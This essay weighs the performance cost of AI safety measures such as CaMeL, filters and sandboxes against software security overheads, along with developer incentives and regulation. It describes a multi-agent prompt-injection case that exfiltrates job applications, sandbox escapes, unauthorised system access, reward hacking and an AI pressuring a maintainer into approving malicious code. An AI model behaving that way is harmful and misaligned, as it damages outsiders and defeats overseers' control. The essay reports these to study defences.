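The benefit may be shrinking as well. In a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against an undefended GPT-4.1 but never against an undefended GPT-5.5. Based on that test alone, a developer might see no reason to give up 13 points of task success. However, Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the attacks in the test may be too weak, and point out that adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model included in large-scale testing. Stack cookies also stopped many attacks until attackers found ways round them.

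### When protected agents work together

Giving every agent its own copy of CaMeL does not protect a group of agents. In one experiment, a user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications. A second agent fetched the applications from a database, where an attacker had hidden an instruction to email them to an outside address. The coordinating agent did not obey the instruction, but it included the summary, with the instruction still in it, in its request to a third agent. That agent treated the whole request as trusted and followed the hidden instruction.

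The researchers divided each request between agents into two parts. One part contains instructions, and the interpreter prevents anything from a tool from entering it. The other contains data, which the receiving agent's privileged model never sees. This stopped all the attacks in the test but lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average, or less than one point for the two strongest models. The failure this fixed resembles the trouble that memory-safety tools had with unprotected libraries, because in both cases information about what was safe got lost at a boundary.

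Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. They normally look at the screen after every click, but a privileged model that never receives untrusted data cannot. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the model write a plan with branches for everything it might encounter, such as a pop-up asking about cookies. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with about 4 in AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, although some smaller models improved.

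Even then, an attacker could display a fake cookie pop-up and get the agent to click on it, because the plan already included clicking on cookie pop-ups. A policy can restrict who receives an email, but it is hard to write one for clicks because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen.

### Cheaper ways to stop prompt injection

CapLite, a November 2026 design for small language models, does not have the model write security code. According to *CapLite* (2026), the design used an average of 17,100 tokens per task, compared with 93,700 for CaMeL and 28,000 for an undefended agent. No attack succeeded against CapLite, while 20 of 13,935 succeeded against CaMeL. The two designs completed about the same share of tasks under attack.

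That share was only about 29%. Three other defences completed 35% to 41%, but let through 214 to 676 attacks. CapLite therefore removed CaMeL's extra token use but did not recover the lost task success. Using fewer tokens than an undefended agent also may not be a real saving if the agent gives up on more tasks.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a simpler defence than CaMeL, a filter that uses a language model to remove suspicious instructions from whatever a tool returns. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, no attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 74.1% of tasks when nobody attacked it, over 20 points more than CaMeL. But they concluded that such a simple defence could get a perfect score only because the tests were too easy. On another test, 16.3% of attacks still succeeded, though they attribute this partly to the test counting harmless actions as attacks. Whether CaMeL's protection is worth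 completing fewer tasks depends on how the two defences perform against attacks that the benchmarks do not yet contain.

Some researchers want much broader guarantees than CaMeL offers. In proposals for guaranteed-safe AI, engineers would build a mathematical model of the world an AI system acts in and define precisely which outcomes are unacceptable. A verifier would then have to prove that the system's actions keep the risk of those outcomes below a set limit. Few measurements exist of the labor and computing time this would require. For a general-purpose assistant, writing an accurate model of the world might take the most work, and overhead reported as a percentage of running time would not include that work.

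### Why the percentages are not interchangeable

The table puts the main AI results next to some of the security overheads.

| Measure | What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened C++ library | Performance of Google's servers | 0.30% lower |
| Apple's C extension | Running time on benchmarks | 5.1% longer |
| SoftBound with CETS | Running time on benchmarks | 116% longer |
| Spectre mitigations, older Intel processors | Basic kernel operations | Over 30% slower |
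| InstructGPT, before the remedy | SQuADv2 score | 17.8 points lower |
| InstructGPT, after the remedy | SQuADv2 score | 0.2 points higher |
| Safety training of s1.1-32B | Average of three reasoning tests | 7.1 or 30.9 points lower |
| Anthropic's filters, 2025 | Computing to run the model | 23.7% more |
| Anthropic's filters, 2026 | Computing to run the model | About 1% more |
| CaMeL with GPT-4o | Tasks completed without an attack | 29.4 points lower |
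| CaMeL with GPT-4o | Input tokens | About 180% more |

A program with bounds checks gives the same correct results slightly later, so its owner can make up for a 5% slowdown by buying about 5% more computing power. More computing power can also make up for a filter that adds 1% to a model's computing, though not for the requests it wrongly refuses. But it cannot necessarily make up for failed tasks. If CaMeL completes 53.6% of tasks and its failures are random, allowing up to three attempts at each task would raise the figure to 90%. On average it would need 1.7 attempts, and so nearly five times as many input tokens as an undefended agent making one attempt. Someone would also have to notice each failure before the agent tried again, and retrying will not help if a task fails because the privileged model needs information it is not allowed to have.

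Task success percentages can also mislead on their own. With CaMeL, the agent's success rate falls by 29.4 percentage points, which means it completes 35% fewer tasks. On a four-choice test such as GPQA, guessing scores about 25%, so a fall from 59% to 35% removes most of a model's advantage over guessing.

An average refusal rate doesn't show which users are refused most. A rate of 0.05% would hardly matter to most people, but the refusals are likely to fall mainly on those who ask about chemistry or biology, and repeated refusals could seriously hinder a chemist's work. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, used alone, flagged more harmless scientific requests than their other filters did.

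### The missing price of aligned goals

All these experiments start with an existing method and a failure that researchers know how to recognise, such as a harmful answer or an email to the wrong person. Nobody yet has a method that reliably gives a highly capable AI system the right goals, so researchers cannot compare a system with and without one. They would also need a test to distinguish a system with good goals from one that behaves well only because it is being tested.

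CaMeL protects a trustworthy privileged model, which plans the task, from instructions that come from untrusted sources. If that model had harmful aims of its own, it could write them into the program, and the interpreter would run every step that the policies allowed. CaMeL's performance penalty is therefore not an estimate of the penalty for defending against such a model.

InstructGPT's small performance loss is no better a guide. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model to produce answers that about 40 contractors would prefer, and acknowledged that their approach did not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. Safety training may also change a model less deeply than its behaviour suggests. *EvalSafetyGap* describes evidence from some models that later training changes refusals more readily than wider knowledge and reasoning. If that is generally true, the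 small losses in recent experiments come from changing a model's answers, and changing its goals could reduce performance far more, or far less.

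## Whether AI developers would pay for structural safety

AI developers already pay for some safety measures, and their documents describe several. Most are filters, monitors and sandboxes, which limit what a model can do without changing its goals.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with filters to block requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and with stronger protection against theft of the model. It accepted the expense as a precaution, although it had not yet established that the model was dangerous enough for its own safety policy to require these measures. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company still runs such filters on the models it sells, and they also block attempts to write malicious software.

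Developers have mostly described partial defences against prompt injection. When Anthropic began a limited trial of a browser agent in August 2025, its safeguards had reduced the success rate of test attacks from 23.6% to 11.2%. The Chrome agent that Google described that December came closer to a structural design. A second model checks each action the agent proposes but never receives the text of the web page, so a malicious page cannot inject instructions into it directly. Chrome also limits which sites the agent may use for a task. But the model that plans the task still reads the page, which CaMeL does not allow, so an attack can change the plan, and the later checks have to block any harmful actions that result.

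Developers use sandboxes more than any other structural defence. Anthropic, for example, now blocks all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. But a sandbox is only as secure as its own code. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a sealed sandbox during an evaluation by exploiting an unknown vulnerability, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its system was looking for secret information it could use to cheat on the test.

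### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It gave itself four years and set up a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. Less than a year later both had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Fortune (2024), citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that the team never came close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

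One person told Fortune that OpenAI had never settled the terms of its promise of computing power. As Quartz relayed, the promise could have meant either 20% or 5% a year for four years. OpenAI later wrote that it had promised the computing power to AI safety, not to that team.

Even if OpenAI had fully honoured its pledge, the share of its computing power going to safety research would soon have become small. Suppose the company had 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubled its capacity every year. By the fourth year it would have 800 units. Safety research would receive 20 of them (2.5%) on the generous reading and 5 (0.6%) on the other.

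Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's spending either. In autumn 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion.

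### Safety policies that allow for rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. Since April 2025 it has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change. Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one that no longer commits it to stop while competitors continue. Both companies were allowing for the possibility that a developer that restricts itself alone will fall behind its competitors without removing the danger.

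Anthropic's July 2026 policy includes a threshold for acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress, plausibly due to AI, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the Anthropic study, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had crossed the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

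### Before an incident and after one

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of what it gave up for safety in 2026. The table also includes its 2025 precaution and two later decisions.

| Date | What Anthropic gave up | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Computing and effort for Claude Opus 4's safeguards | Precaution |
| February 2026 | Three days of training | Signs of cheating during training |
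| April 2026 | Changes to training environments, for about a month | Faulty environments |
| April to early summer 2026 | Work of about 150 product engineers, and most new features | Growing exposure to attack |
| August 2026 | Some evaluations, and several weeks of higher-risk training | Models had entered real computer systems |
| October 2026 | Live internet access in internal evaluations | Claude had acted on real websites |
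| November 2026 | An earlier start on its next model | Safety and security concerns |

The first four came before any known harm to outsiders, although two followed warnings from the company's own monitoring. In February, engineers noticed that a model was finding ways to earn rewards in training without doing the task. They went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. During the April freeze, they flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults and reinstated each one only after fixing it.

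These sacrifices were real but limited. If each of the 150 engineers cost $500,000 a year, three months of their work would cost about $19 million. Postponing features may have cost Anthropic much more in lost sales, but the company has given no figure.

The August measures followed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an outside evaluator's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic admits it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It added a filter that blocks escape attempts before they run, and asked partners to run cyber evaluations without internet access by default.

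Some other internal evaluations evidently kept their access. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic cut live web access for internal evaluations in October, after it found that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions. Cutting access comes close to a structural fix because it removes a whole class of accident, but it also prevents Anthropic from testing how its models behave on live websites. The company accepted that loss for cyber evaluations after the first incidents, and for the rest only after more incidents came to light.

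The last entry may be the most expensive. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Anthropic made the decision after months of incidents but also to prevent worse ones, so it fits neither group neatly. OpenAI has accepted a different kind of delay, saying it will not go public this year while it continues its safety work, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026).

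### The decision rule for an AI developer

Under the decision rule for software vendors, a company pays for a fix if C < s × Δp × L + R. The terms look different for an AI developer:

| Term | Compared with a software vendor |
|---|---|
| C, cost of the fix | Small for filters, but large if the fix delays a model or makes it less capable |
| s, developer's share of the loss | Very small in a catastrophe, larger for failures that drive customers away |
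| Δp, fall in the chance of the loss | Unknown, and the subject of most of the disagreement |
| L, total loss | Possibly far larger |
| R, sales gained and penalties avoided | Substantial for reliable agents, uncertain for protection against rare disasters |

A company cannot lose more than it is worth. If a developer worth $500 billion caused a $10 trillion catastrophe, it would bear at most 5% of the loss.

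Suppose five such developers each add one percentage point to the chance of that catastrophe, which would bankrupt all five no matter who caused it. A safe design would cost each of them $20 billion, mostly through delay. A developer that adopts it alone reduces its expected loss by 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, which is less than the design costs, so it refuses. If all five adopt it, the chance falls by five points and each developer's expected loss falls by $25 billion, which is more than the design costs. Society would gain even if only one developer adopted it, since its expected loss would fall by 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion.

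In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies described roughly this problem. They wrote that each company and country faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow the whole field.

Agreement would not be enough if the developers thought the danger was small. If each developer believed it added only a tenth of a percentage point to the danger, joint adoption would save each one $2.5 billion, and all five would refuse to spend $20 billion.

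### What a three-month delay could mean

How much a delay sets a developer back depends on how fast the field is moving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement used an index of scores from many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

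At that speed, stopping for three months gives up 5.7 months of progress at the old pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speed ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis, so the loss could be from 3.3 to 8.7 months. The estimate falls to 1.4 times the old pace when METR includes other companies' models.

The commercial effect of a pause depends on how fast rivals are moving. If they are still moving at the old pace, a developer that stops for three months and then works at 1.9 times that pace regains its former lead about 3.3 months after resuming. If they are also moving at 1.9 times the old pace, the developer stays three months behind, and the difference in ability is almost twice what a three-month gap used to produce.

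Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). This is milder than a complete stop. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If a company gave up all AI help for three months and its progress fell from 1.9 to about 1.2 times the old pace, it would lose as much progress as it used to make in 2.2 months.

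That figure could be too low or too high. Cotra argues that faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so researchers may now need to work about ten times as fast as they would without AI just to keep progress at twice its old rate. Without AI they might fall below their old pace. But Amodei's plan would let them keep using older models, so they would lose much less than all of their AI help.

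A three-month pause is also short compared with the "extra year or two" Amodei wants before models reach critical levels of ability. At 1.9 times the old pace, two years of progress takes under 13 months, so restoring the lost time would take more than 11 months of delay, or almost four such pauses.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its report, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This suggests that AI companies place a high value on staying ahead of competitors.

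### Why developers might pay

Only a few AI companies would have to agree. Spectre mitigations spread quickly partly because a few manufacturers and software makers could protect most computers. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours on one Saturday in September 2026. But the companies moved fastest on the least expensive proposal. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same.

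Central deployment makes a fix easier to distribute. Most customers use the leading models through the developer's own servers, so a new filter protects them all at once, without anyone recompiling an old library. Google was in a similar position when it turned on bounds checks for its own services. This advantage disappears when a developer publishes a model's parameters, because anyone can then run the model without the filters.

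Investment can also reduce the overhead of safeguards, and developers who deploy an inefficient safeguard have a reason to improve it. Anthropic's filters became far more efficient within about a year of use. According to Carruth, bounds checks stayed slow partly because so few C++ programs used them.

Some safety work pays for itself. Writers on AI safety use the term "alignment windfall" for an investment that helps with alignment and also improves the company's finances, within 3 to 12 months on one definition. The standard example is training with human feedback, because customers preferred the models it produced. Sandboxing can be another example. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing its coding agent reduced requests for user approval by 84% in internal use, because the agent could act freely inside fixed limits.

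Developers would probably pay to repair training environments too, because a customer who asks for working code does not want a model that has learned to pass the tests with code that doesn't work. Elicit, an AI research assistant, breaks research questions into steps that people can inspect, which makes its answers more trustworthy for users whose reputations depend on them.

Companies can only pursue the windfalls they know about, so academic research could help by revealing more of them. But customers mainly reward protection against failures they notice, so a model that behaves well in ordinary use but badly in one rare, important situation could satisfy them for years.

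### Why they might refuse

The main obstacle is that structural safety could delay releases. Kokotajlo expected that training an AI system to have human values would only slightly reduce performance or raise running costs, but would probably take longer to get right than other approaches. A developer might willingly use such a method if it were ready, but refuse to delay a release for it. Joe Benton, a former Anthropic safety employee, wrote that many safety researchers felt their companies were "trapped in a race" because less conscientious people would take their place if they stopped.

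Much of the harm also falls on outsiders. Hugging Face had no part in the evaluation that led OpenAI's models to attack it. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. Such incidents embarrass developers somewhat, but people outside the company often have to investigate and repair the damage.

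There is also no agreed proof that a larger disaster is likely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If specialists with access to internal data can disagree about a warning sign, a manager who wants to release a model can usually find a respectable reason to go ahead.

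Many AI safeguards also reduce what a product can do. If an agent fails more tasks under CaMeL, customers can switch to a rival whose agent completes more.

There is no known fix for bad aims in an AI system, so developers can only fund research, contain their systems or delay them, and none of these is guaranteed to produce a fix. OpenAI's 20% pledge committed resources to such research, but it was easy to postpone because no product depended on it.

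### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Existing code was the largest obstacle to memory safety. AI developers replace their main models every few months, so they could introduce a safer design without translating billions of lines of code. This advantage may not last, because businesses are building tools and procedures around agents that read anything and choose their next step freely. Each of those tools would need new documentation before it could work with CaMeL, so the longer developers wait, the more work conversion will take.

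A vendor can usually repair a memory flaw after an attack. The damage may be severe, but the industry learns from it and comes under pressure to act. In 2026, Anthropic made several improvements in response to incidents. But learning from incidents works only if people can recover from them. If a very capable system escaped control and prevented its developers from correcting it, the first serious incident might leave nobody able to apply the lesson. This possible loss gives AI developers a stronger reason than software companies had to adopt structural safety before an incident, but they have to decide without the experience that persuaded those companies.

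Security researchers can demonstrate a flaw such as Spectre before criminals use it, and they can demonstrate prompt injection just as directly. A model's bad aims are harder to demonstrate because the model may behave well whenever it detects a test.

Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own rewards. Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations. The experiment gives developers a reason to pay for better training environments, though it does not show how likely a normally trained model is to develop such aims.

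Structural fixes are also weaker for AI than for ordinary software because a capable model may search for flaws in its own sandbox, as OpenAI's models did in July. A bounds check has to withstand attackers outside the program, but the program itself does not look for ways around it. Each new generation of models may be better at finding flaws, so developers would have to keep strengthening the sandbox. They can use AI to help, and Anthropic already has its models probe its sandboxes for weaknesses.

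### Making payment compulsory

Regulation could solve the five-developer problem by making every company accept the drawbacks of structural safety at once. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight on high-risk AI systems. The EU postponed these duties through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of them were due to apply. They will now apply to systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

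Until those dates, the penalties add nothing to R, and a developer may release several generations of models in 16 months. The dates were postponed largely because technical standards were not ready. Memory safety has also lacked agreed standards, but engineers know what the term means. A regulator can require a sandbox, an audit or a waiting period, but nobody can yet write a test that certifies that a model has good aims.

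The high-risk rules mainly concern particular uses of AI. Developers of the most capable general models already have a separate duty to assess and reduce serious risks, and can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined at most €1.2 billion. If a three-month delay would lose it €3 billion in sales, waiting would cost more than the fine, even if the fine were certain. European authorities can also restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost the developer far more than the fine.

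*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day. Amodei's proposals include compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and government power to block training or releases. OpenAI's leaders said companies should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems.

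David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The objection has some merit, because large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones, and a pause could keep the current leaders ahead. But a waiting period for the most advanced models would first delay the companies proposing it. Whether it protected them from competition would depend on which models it covered.

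Rivals that agree to slow development may also break competition law, so Amodei has asked the US government for waivers. Altman has said that OpenAI does not need to wait for legislation or an exemption before addressing safety. That is true of measures a company can adopt alone, such as filters and sandboxes, but a joint limit on the pace of development is much closer to the kind of agreement competition law forbids.

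A national rule would still leave foreign developers free to continue. Amodei thinks the most achievable agreement with authoritarian governments is a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, followed by joint testing before release. He considers a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves harder to achieve. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while preserving deterrence. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin suggests that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

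Any such limit also needs inspectors. Governments could count many missiles from satellites, but outsiders might not notice a company using a new model for internal research. Embedded evaluators are meant to fill this gap. METR's work at Anthropic shows that they can learn a lot, but the company controlled what they could publish, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. Inspectors with a legal right to the data would not depend on the developer's goodwill in this way.
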